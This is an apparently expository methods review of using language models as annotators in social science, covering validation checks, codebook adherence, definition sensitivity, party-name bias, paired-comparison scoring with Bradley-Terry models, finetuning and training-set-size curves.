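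Invented texts are cleaner than real posts, so the researcher also needs to check the labels on the corpus. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) examines whether a model's measure correlates more strongly with its target than with related constructs. Applying this test to fear appeals would require coders to label the same posts for fear, anger and negativity.

A model can easily pass this comparison when the target is rare. Suppose 3 per cent of posts are fear appeals, 40 per cent are negative, and every fear appeal is negative. A model marks 3 per cent of posts, all of them negative, but only a quarter of those are fear appeals. Its labels correlate at 0.23 with the coders' fear labels and at 0.22 with their negativity labels, so it passes. The correlation with negativity can't go much higher, because a label that covers 3 per cent of posts can't correlate strongly with one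 that covers 40 per cent. Reading the false positives is more revealing, since it would show that all of them are negative posts.

### What published studies check

Desai and colleagues screened 2,143 papers and found 50 measurement tasks in the 27 that qualified. Researchers offered convergent evidence for 38 of the tasks (the article's text says 39, but its figure shows 38). Evidence of hypothesis validity was the next most common kind, but far less common. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind. The papers reported no validation for the other 8 tasks, 5 of which supplied data for a paper's main study.

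The convergent evidence was also often weak. For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another computational method, sometimes in addition to human labels. Eight of these comparisons used an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists. In six of the eight, the researchers had not checked whether the tool worked on their task. In one case, researchers had human labels for 50 of 68,000 posts. If fear appeals made up 3 per cent of the corpus, 50 random posts would contain one or two.

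For 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Seven tasks had a dictionary-style definition in the prompt, and only four had detailed rules for what to include and exclude. Some of the checks in the table are impossible without a definition that separates the concept from similar ones, such as fear from anger.

Desai and colleagues adapted this three-way scale from *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), which explains why the problem has grown with language models. Expert coders ask whether strikes count, or how many people must turn up. A model prompted only with the word "protest" gives every text a plausible label even when such points are unsettled, which Halterman and Keith call silent failure. They compare four real codebooks. If angry young people smash shop windows, for example, the event can count as a protest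 for the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, but not for the conflict database ACLED, which excludes violence by protesters. Neither definition is more accurate. Halterman and Keith also show by simulation that neither a better model nor a later statistical correction can fix an incomplete codebook.

### The researcher's definition or the model's

A full definition helps only if the model applies it. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether small open models do this, using three political codebooks on protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos.

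In one test, Halterman and Keith added an absurd exclusion rule to the Pakistan codebook, saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the documents. A model that follows the codebook should drop the category only when both additions are present, and it passes only if it gets all four combinations of altered and unaltered codebook and document right. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both did poorly. Both models also did worse when Halterman and Keith replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or attached each name to a different category's definition. In another experiment, Mistral's score rose when they deleted the definitions from a stripped-down codebook and left only the names.

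Mistral sometimes appeared to follow a word in the text or the ordinary meaning of a label instead of the codebook's definition. It labelled one news story a rally, the word used in the story's first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also labelled a promise of financial support to university students "welfare", although the codebook excludes education from that category.

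Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the swapping test more carefully on the same three datasets. They reassigned the definitions among the category names in ten different ways and ran 1,000 documents through each version. If "rally" is given the definition of a march, a model that follows the codebook should label marches "rally". The table gives the results for Mistral 7B.

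| Dataset | Categories | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label or an invalid answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US protests | 8 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% | 67% |

On the protest data, the model's labels matched the reassigned definition slightly less often than the 12.5 per cent expected from picking one of the eight labels at random.

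Finetuning can teach a model conventions that the codebook never states, but it did little to help models follow the codebook's definitions. Mishra and colleagues finetuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset's human labels. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but adherence to the reassigned definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points. Halterman and Keith had also found that a model finetuned on one codebook did poorly on codebooks it had not seen. A researcher who finetunes a model and then revises a definition will therefore probably get labels that reflect the old one.

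These experiments are limited because the models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and because the swapped codebooks are unrealistic, since no researcher would define a rally as a march. More realistically, a researcher's definition might differ slightly from the usual sense of a word, for example by counting polite, accurate criticism as negative.

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested that case with newer models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They collected competing published definitions of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Each model labelled the same texts under each definition. The researchers counted how often the label changed between definitions and, for comparison, how often it changed when they only reworded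 a definition.

For every concept and every model, a new definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as a rewording did. Competing definitions changed between 2.9 and 61.0 per cent of labels, and rewordings changed between 1.4 and 22.2 per cent. The 61.0 per cent is a poor guide because it comes from Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, where the texts were single-sentence claims without the facts that some definitions require. With five of the six prompts, the model gave nearly every claim the same label. The protest and assassination samples were chosen to include many borderline cases, so a random sample would probably show smaller changes.

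So models do respond to definitions, but a changed label may still be wrong under the new definition. Mamaev and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by He and colleagues that fits both sets of results. A fuller codebook raised macro F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, yet every method had a weighted F1 below 0.20 once the names and definitions were shuffled. Definitions seem to refine what a category name already suggests, but models seem to follow the name when the two conflict. It therefore makes sense to choose names whose everyday meaning is close to the definition. For Geer's concept of negativity, "criticises an opponent" is a safer label than "negative".

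### Right labels from the wrong cues

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that we cannot tell from a model's agreement with coders how it arrived at its labels. The model may use a shortcut, a surface feature that correlates with the concept but isn't part of it, like crime in the example at the start of this section. The paper relies on other people's experiments and contains no new data.

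In the clearest of these, McCoy and colleagues trained models, including BERT, on an ordinary language task: judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The models got fewer than 10 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 97 per cent for expert annotators.

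A study of speed dating by Matz and colleagues is closer to social science, and its outcome, whether a pair exchanged contact details, does not depend on anyone's reading of the text. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and scored the daters' attraction to each other. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both the model and the raters treated negation as a sign of rejection, when in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Scoring the model against human labels would have counted their shared mistake as accuracy. This is one study with small correlations, and people swap numbers for reasons other than attraction, but only a predictive check could have uncovered the problem.

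Pita also gives an example of how much a prompt can change a measurement. In one study of moral language, a model with no examples in its prompt marked comments as appealing to authority 96 per cent more often than human coders did. With examples, it marked them 38 per cent less often than the coders did. Pita infers that the model was not measuring the concept. The examples may instead have shifted the model's cut-off between yes and no while it still ranked the comments sensibly, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. In a separate study of the same concept, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.25, against 0.67 for the best human annotator.

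*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares human and model labels of the ideology of political news articles. On strongly partisan topics, the link between sentiment and ideology had the same direction in all the labels. In one group of articles, however, zero-shot models produced a link that was absent from the human labels, apparently because the models relied on surface cues in electoral content. Finetuning on human labels reduced the effect.

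Pita's remedy, called grain calibration, splits the concept into yes-or-no questions and has the model quote the words that support each answer. A stated rule, such as a logistic regression fitted to human labels, then combines the answers. The researcher compares the rule's weights with the theory and rewrites the questions if the two don't match.

For fear appeals, the questions might be whether the post presents a threat, whether the threat concerns the audience or people they care about, and whether the wording dwells on the danger. If nearly all the weight fell on the first question, a ministry's announcement of a hospital closure would score about the same as the post about the child and the ambulance.

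Pita has not yet published a full demonstration, though a later paper on moral language is supposed to provide one. Two weaknesses are already visible. The weights come from human labels, so a mistake that the coders and the model share can survive. The model could also use a shortcut on each question. Pita would keep splitting the questions until each can be answered from surface wording, which is feasible for "presents a threat" but much harder for "dwells on the danger".

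### Party names and other sources of bias

A shortcut does the most harm when it is tied to something the study compares, such as parties. In a 2018 experiment, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer had ten coders judge 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. They removed the original party references and assigned a party name, or none, at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for...".

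In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B label the same statements. Each model labelled every statement ten times with each party name attached and ten times with no name. The table shows how much each name shifted the labels compared with no name, as coefficients from an ordered logistic regression. A coefficient above zero means a shift towards "positive", and the standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.20.

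| Party named in the statement | Human coders | Four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

People and models leaned in the same direction, but people reacted only to the two outer parties, while the models also reacted to the Social Democrats and, more weakly, to the People's Party.

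The data give less firm support to Vallejo Vera and Driggers's conclusion that the bias is larger in models. Coefficients of this type grow when labels contain less random variation, and labels from a majority vote over ten runs at temperature 0 contain little. Percentage points are easier to compare. In the matching analysis, naming the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 points for people and 46 for models, but the increase for models was 14 points in a simpler analysis that ignores differences between statements. The effect of naming the Social Democrats is better evidence that models and people differ, because it was zero for people.

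GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders varied with the party a statement was attributed to. Its alpha with them averaged 0.55, but was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the Freedom Party.

Using the party's name is sometimes reasonable. "Modern and objective" probably means something stricter from the Freedom Party than from the Greens, and a codebook may allow coders to take the author into account. But if the study compares how parties talk about immigration, part of the difference it finds will come from the model's associations with those parties. The same could happen with fear appeals if a model associates them with the far right. Rerunning a few hundred posts with the party names swapped would measure the effect. Deleting the names may not remove it, since GPT-4 could usually identify a politician's party from a single tweet in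 Törnberg's test.

Coders' own backgrounds affect what they label as racist. In a study described in *Transformative Tools, Emerging Challenges* (Choucair, Kathirgamalingam and colleagues, 2024), 164 crowd-workers each judged whether 15 short paragraphs from German news outlets were racist. The full set of 360 paragraphs came from mainstream papers and far-right sites, and each mentioned a group that racism might target. Coders who had experienced racism or were more aware of it labelled the paragraphs systematically differently from other coders. Giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o personas with the same characteristics also changed their labels significantly. The summary includes no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether either difference would alter a study's conclusions.

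They recommend accepting such disagreement, or even deliberately introducing it, where it reflects valid differences between readers. That suits a study of how different readers perceive racism, but a study that needs one label per paragraph still has to decide whose judgement defines the concept. Prompting a model without a persona doesn't avoid this choice, because its default labels also reflect some mixture of views. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which examines social-desirability bias in model labels, concludes that researchers should treat the annotator as part of the measuring instrument.

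### Human coding under the same tests

Defenders of language models can fairly reply that human coding seldom meets these standards. The party-name experiment first found bias in people. Human reference labels are often wrong or poorly documented. When Halterman and Keith reread samples from their three datasets, they disagreed with 4 to 10 per cent of the original human labels. Desai and colleagues also found undefined concepts in codebooks written for people, and five of the papers they reviewed gave no agreement figure for their human labels. In their own audit, two coders divided the papers between them instead of both coding every paper.

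Correcting errors in human-coded data has also changed published findings. According to Mamaev and colleagues, Gibler and colleagues rechecked a widely used dataset of military disputes between states and revised about two-thirds of it. Whether both states were satisfied with the status quo had been an established predictor of escalation, but it no longer predicted escalation in the revised data.

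Desai and colleagues answer that a vague concept is still more dangerous in a prompt than in a human codebook, because people may share an understanding from their training and meetings, while nobody can trace where a model's understanding came from. This is true of a well-run coding team but less convincing for coders who have only a written definition. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that a clearer codebook reduced disagreement among human coders as well as among capable models, which suggests that the coders' shared training in political science had not filled the gaps in the vaguer codebook.

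The reply is a good reason to test people and models in the same way, but it does not make a model's labels valid. Models are also far easier to test. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer could show each coder a given statement under only one party name, because a person who saw it again under another name would remember it. A model keeps no memory between requests, so Vallejo Vera and Driggers could use all five versions of every statement. A model can also apply two competing definitions to the same thousand posts. This would take a human team weeks, and it might still fail if the coders could not forget the first definition.

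## Graded concepts: scores, paired comparisons and finetuned models

In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding* (Carlson and Montgomery 2017), trained online workers read the transcripts of two campaign advertisements at a time and picked the more negative one. The 935 advertisements came from the 2008 US Senate races, and each appeared in about 20 pairs. Enough comparisons can place every advertisement on one scale, whereas a yes-or-no label does not distinguish a mild complaint about a voting record from an accusation of fraud.

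Paired comparison also spares coders from deciding what a 6 out of 9 means. One coder's 6 may be another's 4, but the two can still agree on which of two advertisements is harsher. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that the workers' comparisons gave more reliable scores than experts' direct ratings did.

The instructions determine what the scale measures. Attacks on a candidate's character count as more negative than attacks on a record, and pure attacks count as more negative than contrasts between two candidates. If both advertisements praise someone, the worker picks the less flattering one. The scale therefore runs from warm praise to harsh attack. An advertisement that only states a policy ranks as more negative than one that calls the candidate a leader, although neither criticises anyone and neither is negative under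 Geer's definition.

### From comparisons to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It gives each text i a score zᵢ and assumes that the probability of a coder picking text i over text j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i over j) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

Two texts with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring text wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88 per cent. Software finds the scores that make the coders' choices most probable.

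Here are three invented posts:

- A: "The mayor promised 200 new nurses and hired 60."
- B: "The mayor broke a promise to our hospital."
- C: "The mayor lied to every patient in this city."

Suppose 20 coders compare each pair of three texts, A, B and C, for negativity. Fifteen pick B over A, 15 pick C over B, and 18 pick C over A, so the odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. In the model, the gap between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1.10 for odds of 3 to 1 and 2.20 for 9 to 1. Scores of −1.10 for A, 0 for B and 1.10 for C therefore fit all three results. Real comparisons rarely fit exactly, so the model estimates the scores that fit them best overall.

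Adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry score would change none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The scores can show that post C is more negative than post A, but not that either is negative. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to compare the 2014 campaign with the 2019 one needs pairs that contain a post from each. If C won every comparison, its best-fitting score would be infinite, and the software would have to add a penalty to keep it finite. This problem matters more with a language model, which tends to repeat its choices, than with 20 different people.

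### Four ways to get a score from a model

The simplest way to measure a graded concept is to ask the model for a number, such as how negative a post is from 1 to 9. If the model gives post A a 5 and posts B and C a 7 each, the scores don't show the difference that most coders saw between B and C.

The probabilities that the model gives to the nine digits before it answers may still contain that difference. The researcher can average the digits, weighted by these probabilities, instead of keeping only the most probable one:

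score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

Both sums run over the answers s from 1 to 9. Dividing by the total matters because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't on the scale.

| Post | Probabilities of the answers | Most probable answer | Weighted score | Bradley-Terry score from the 20 coders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4: 0.2, 5: 0.7, 6: 0.1 | 5 | 4.9 | −1.10 |
| B | 5: 0.1, 6: 0.3, 7: 0.6 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 |
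| C | 7: 0.6, 8: 0.3, 9: 0.1 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.10 |

Licht and colleagues ended their scale at 9 because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens. Weighting also requires access to the token probabilities, which commercial services restrict. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, at least one of the nine answers was usually missing from the 20 most probable tokens that OpenAI's service returned. A researcher can approximate the weighted score by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and averaging the answers, but this costs many times more.

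Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025), in *How to train your stochastic parrot*, built continuous measures from the probabilities of words such as "positive" and "negative", and their test texts included Carlson and Montgomery's advertisements. For a sarcastic tweet congratulating the US Supreme Court on record low public confidence, GPT-3 gave "negative" a probability of 77 per cent and GPT-4 gave it 99 per cent. GPT-4 was more accurate on this tweet, but its 99 per cent measures certainty about the category, not the strength of the criticism. A perfect model would also give "negative" a probability near 100 per cent for Post A, which is mild but unmistakably a criticism. The same is true of a typed decision model's answer to a yes-or-no question, so measuring degree requires answer options that are themselves degrees.

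A language model can also compare two texts at a time, as Carlson and Montgomery's workers did, and a Bradley-Terry model can turn its choices into scores. The order of the texts can sway the choice, so Licht and colleagues prompted the model four times for each pair, swapping the order of the texts and the labels "1" and "2". In their worked example, the probability of picking the same text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651, an average of 0.688, so a single prompt could have led the model to pick either text. Covering the 9,489 pairs of advertisements this way takes 37,956 requests, against 935 to rate each advertisement once. Paired prompting can still suit questions about change over time. *PairScale* (Sarkar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to score attitudes to two contested issues in two political communities on Reddit between the 2016 presidential campaign and the 2022 midterms.

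The fourth way is to finetune a model on human comparisons. Licht and colleagues borrowed a technique that AI companies use to train chatbots on people's preferences. The model reads one text x and returns one number, r(x). For each training pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ(r(x_h) − r(x_l)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

where x_h is the text that the human picked and x_l is the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry probability of the human's choice, turned into a penalty. If the model gives post C a 1.2 and post B a 0.4, and the human picked C, the loss is 0.37. With the two numbers the other way round it would be 1.17, and training would push them apart in the right direction. Once trained, the model scores each new text on its own, without any comparisons.

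### What the "fear" data measure

Licht and colleagues tested these methods on three sets of human comparisons. The first two are Carlson and Montgomery's.

| Concept | Texts | Number of texts | Human comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negativity | Advertisements from the 2008 US Senate races | 935 | 9,489 |
| Fear of immigration | Answers to an open-ended survey question | 334 | 6,489 |
| Grandstanding | Statements by members of the US House in committee hearings | 3,499 | 38,348 |

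Grandstanding means using a hearing to take positions or denounce people instead of seeking information.

The fear scores measure how much worry, anxiety or fear a survey respondent expresses about immigration harming the United States. The instructions tell coders and models to ignore whether the respondent dislikes, resents or blames immigrants, which is a strength because it makes the measure narrower than hostility. But the respondents were describing their own feelings to a researcher and had no audience to persuade, unlike a candidate who warns voters that the ambulance will be an hour away. Good results on these data are therefore weak evidence that a model can score fear appeals.

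Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the human comparisons in each dataset to get reference scores. They then scored 100 texts held out of the training data and measured success by Spearman's rank correlation and root mean squared error. The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the texts in the same order as the reference and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The root mean squared error is the typical distance between a method's scores and the reference scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

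### Bunching

Scores taken directly from a model tend to cluster on a few values. On the 1-to-9 scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, while the reference scores spread across the range. On the fear answers, the reference scores had a symmetrical distribution with two peaks, which none of the models reproduced. The models agreed with one another moderately at best, even when they came from the same company.

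Licht and colleagues suspect that training data and training methods bias models towards certain numbers. In Dolma, a large open collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". The bias is worse on scales from 0 to 100, because models often give scores that are multiples of 5 or 10.

Weighting by probability spreads the scores out only if the model is unsure. On the fear answers, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B both gave 6 most often, but the larger model was much more confident, so weighting smoothed its scores less. On the advertisements, Llama 3.3 70B's weighted scores still clustered around 0.0, 0.9 and 1.0. Its rank correlation with the reference was 0.90, close to Qwen 2.5 72B's 0.92, but its typical error was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Qwen. Either model would be adequate for picking out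 the harshest tenth of the advertisements, but Llama's scores would be a poor choice for estimating how much more negative challengers are than incumbents, because most of the distances between its scores are artefacts.

### How the prompted models did

The table gives results for the largest Qwen model and the smallest Llama model in the study. "Examples" means the prompt included five labelled texts or five labelled pairs.

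| Method | Negativity: rank correlation | Negativity: error | Fear: rank correlation | Fear: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted score, no examples | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted score, examples | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, paired comparisons, examples | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weighted score, no examples | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
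| Llama 3.1 8B, weighted score, examples | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, paired comparisons, examples | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that weighted scores are at least as good as paired comparisons and much cheaper. The table supports this for ranking texts. The people in Carlson and Montgomery's study did better with pairs, but these models did not. On fear, however, both models had smaller errors with paired comparisons when the prompt included examples. Some of that advantage may come from the test itself, because the reference scores are also Bradley-Terry scores, so scores from pairs are likely to be spread out in a similar way.

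The paper is less informative about unweighted scores, which most researchers would try first. Its abstract ranks them below paired comparisons. According to a footnote, weighting by probability improved the scores in nearly every set-up for negativity and in most set-ups for fear, though the footnote's fear results cover only pair accuracy and error. Licht and colleagues don't tabulate the unweighted scores, so it is hard to judge how much worse a researcher's scores would be without access to probabilities.

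Agreement between human raters gives a benchmark for the model. Experts who rated the same texts directly had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the workers' Bradley-Terry scores for negativity and 0.77 for fear. Qwen 2.5 72B correlated more strongly with the workers' scores, at 0.91 for negativity and 0.85 for fear. Its correlation with the experts' ratings was about the same for negativity (0.90) but lower for fear (0.72).

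The workers' scores also contain mistakes. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of fear answers that the workers' scores and Qwen's scores ranked in opposite orders, choosing the sharpest conflicts. Four people then compared the answers in each pair without knowing which ranking was which. The majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the workers' scores on one, and the other 18 had no clear winner. Two of the four judges were co-authors, and agreement among the four was modest (alpha = 0.41), but a split of 41 to 1 is too lopsided for either to explain. Some of a model's measured error on these data is therefore probably noise in the workers' scores.

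### How many training pairs?

According to the paper's abstract, 1,000 pairs are enough for a small finetuned model to "match or exceed" prompted models, but a note beneath the detailed results puts the figure at roughly 2,000. The rank correlations for DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder model with less than a hundredth of the parameters of Qwen 2.5 72B, show why a single figure is inadequate.

| Training pairs | Negativity | Fear | Grandstanding |
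| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All available | 0.91 (6,760 pairs) | 0.91 (2,729 pairs) | 0.78 (32,308 pairs) |
| Best prompted model, weighted score | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The finetuned model was slightly ahead of the best prompted model on grandstanding at 500 pairs and overtook it on fear between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs. It never overtook it on negativity, even with 6,760 pairs. The figure of 1,000 is therefore defensible for some combinations of task and model. Llama 3.1 8B, finetuned on 1,000 pairs, reached 0.86 on fear, close enough to 0.87 to call a match. But 1,000 pairs would probably not be enough to beat a good prompt on campaign negativity.

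Many of these gaps are small. DeBERTa's scores on fear varied by about 0.03 across the five data splits with 2,000 pairs, and by 0.06 with 1,000, so the lead of 0.02 at 2,000 pairs could easily be luck. The finetuned Llama's score on fear fell from 0.86 with 1,000 pairs to 0.82 with 2,000, which suggests unstable training more than harm from the extra data. The prompted models' score is also slightly inflated, because Licht and colleagues used the test texts to pick it as the best of ten results, from five models with and without examples.

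The number of training pairs isn't equivalent to a number of labelled texts, because the comparisons each text receives depend on how many texts there are. With 100 of the 334 survey answers held out, 1,000 pairs give each remaining answer about eight or nine comparisons. With the advertisements, 1,000 pairs give each text only two or three. The form of the training labels also affects finetuning. When Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa to predict the Bradley-Terry scores directly, it needed more data than when it learned from the pairs, and its error fluctuated erratically as the training set grew.

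### The fear data a year later

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) reran the comparisons without labelled examples, using Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe. This was part of a wider test on 24 published papers. The rank correlations below are multiplied by 100.

| Task | Jev, no examples | Licht and colleagues' best prompt without examples | Licht and colleagues' finetuned DeBERTa |
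| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear, comparing pairs | 78.7 | 74.0 | 91.0 |
| Fear, rating one text at a time | 77.4 | 81.0 | 91.0 |
| Negativity, comparing pairs | 87.1 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| Negativity, rating one text at a time | 89.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

In the first row, Jev's score of 78.7 is higher than the prompted model's 74.0, but the 74.0 comes from paired prompting without examples. Two other ways of prompting scored higher than Jev. Rating one text at a time with probability weighting gave 81.0, and adding five examples gave 87.

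The gap to the finetuned model is harder to dismiss. Jev is about two years newer than the prompted models in the original study, yet on fear it trailed an encoder finetuned on 2,729 pairs by more than 12 points. Part of the encoder's lead may come from the advantage Törnberg describes, since the same pool of workers supplied both the training pairs and the reference scores. Šuppa and Kopčan found no clear cause for the shortfall. On negativity the gap was only 2 to 4 points, so a tool that needs no training would be good enough for many studies.

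### Averaging over sentences, and a ready-made tool

Researchers often want a score for a whole manifesto or party. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, ask a model where each tweet or sentence stands on a policy or ideological dimension and take the mean of the answers. This method averages across tweets or sentences, whereas probability weighting averages across the possible answers for one text. The best models' estimates correlated above 0.90 with existing benchmarks.

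Averaging sentence scores over a document hides much of their bunching at round numbers. A model that answers only in multiples of ten from 0 to 100 can give a sentence just 11 different scores, but the mean of 200 such scores can take 2,001 values. Averaging also cancels out random errors, so a high correlation for whole documents is weaker evidence about single posts, which Licht and colleagues tested. Averaging does not remove a tendency to rate every sentence from one party too high.

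Le Mens and Gallego measured positions, for which a mean makes sense. For negativity, a mean mixes how often a party attacks with how harshly it does so. On a scale from 1 to 9, a party with one savage post scoring 9 and nine harmless ones scoring 1 averages 1.8, as does a party with eight posts scoring 2 and two scoring 1. A researcher interested in savage attacks should also report the share of posts above a cut-off. Bunching then matters again, because moving the cut-off past a common score can reclassify hundreds of posts at once.

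Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, implement two of these methods in GABRIEL, free software that sends texts to OpenAI's models with standard prompts. One function has the model rate each text from 0 to 100, and another has it compare pairs of texts and converts the results into relative scores, much as chess ratings are calculated. GABRIEL does no finetuning. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes costs $3.46 with GPT-5, compared with about $2,600 for human coders.

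They tested the approach on more than 1,000 tasks that people had annotated, and report that GPT was generally indistinguishable from human evaluators and that the exact prompt did not matter. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, rewording a prompt changed 29 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's labels on one task. Newer models may explain some of the difference. Summarising over so many tasks may also contribute, because the overall result can look excellent even when a few concepts fail badly, as they did in Pangakis and Wolken's 27 tasks. OpenAI funded the research and two of the three authors worked there, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

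Licht and colleagues would expect ratings on a scale like GABRIEL's, which runs from 0 to 100, to bunch. But of the ten ratings that Asirvatham and colleagues print for passages by George W. Bush and Ulysses S. Grant, only two are multiples of five, and the others include 52, 74 and 86. Ten ratings are weak evidence, and a 52 may be no better justified than a 50. Anyone using GABRIEL to rate negativity can check for bunching by plotting the ratings of a few hundred posts. They can check whether small differences are meaningful by having people compare some pairs of posts whose ratings are only a few points apart.

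## How a training-set-size curve is built and read

In the study by Licht and colleagues, an encoder model finetuned on 500 pairs of survey answers scored fear less accurately than the best prompted model, but the same encoder finetuned on 2,000 pairs scored it slightly more accurately. A researcher who tested only one of these sizes could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the size, so a claim that finetuning beats prompting means little without the number of training labels.

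A training-set-size curve makes the comparison at several training sizes instead of one. The researcher finetunes the model on, say, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 labelled texts and plots its test error against the number of labels. Machine-learning researchers call this a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, object that the usual scores, such as accuracy and F1, don't show how strongly training size can affect which method does better. They cite a comparison of two older methods, logistic regression and decision trees, whose curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, was better with little data, and decision trees were better with a lot.

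A prompted model doesn't train on the labels, so its error appears on the plot as a horizontal line. The crossover point is where the finetuned model's falling curve meets that line. The slope of the curve shows how much additional labels, such as the next hundred, would reduce the error. The plateau is the error that the curve approaches as labels accumulate. If the plateau is above the prompted model's line, no number of labels will make the finetuned model more accurate than the prompted one.

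### Building the curve

1. Coders label a random sample of texts. The researcher sets part of it aside as a fixed test set before training any model or writing any prompt.
2. From the remaining labels, the researcher draws the largest training set at random, then draws each smaller set from inside the next larger one.
3. The researcher finetunes the same starting model on each set and scores it on the test set.
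4. The researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, for example five, with new random draws and new seeds.
5. The prompted models, zero-shot and few-shot, label the same test set. Each gets a horizontal line with an interval around it.
6. The researcher compares the finetuned and prompted models text by text.

When each training set contains all the smaller ones, the change in performance from 200 to 400 labels comes from adding 200 texts rather than from drawing a different sample. Doubling the size at each step suits a curve that flattens, because equal steps would put most of the runs on the flat part.

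The split in step 1 needs to keep related texts together. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) finetuned models to sort one person's email and kept every thread entirely in the training data or entirely in the test set. In a campaign corpus, the equivalent of a thread is a slogan that a party posts forty times. Copies on both sides of the split would let the finetuned model score well by memorizing them.

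The seeds in step 4 are numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the order in which the model reads the training texts. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, finetuned BERT hundreds of times on the same data and changed only the seeds. On three datasets with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, the standard deviation of the score was between 0.06 and 0.10, partly because some runs failed and did little better than always giving the most common label. On a dataset with 67,000 examples, it was 0.003. Many social scientists have fewer labels than even those small datasets, so if they do only one run per size, the point where the curve crosses the line can depend heavily on the seed.

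The training settings should also be retuned at each training-set size, because the best values can change a lot (Viering and Loog). *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) reports that DeBERTa, trained on 1,000 labelled requests to a digital assistant in 150 categories, reached a macro F1 of 0.52 under one training schedule and 0.77 under another. The better schedule also came with a different method of selecting the final model, so the two effects can't be separated, but a researcher who had used only the worse schedule would have placed the curve far too low.

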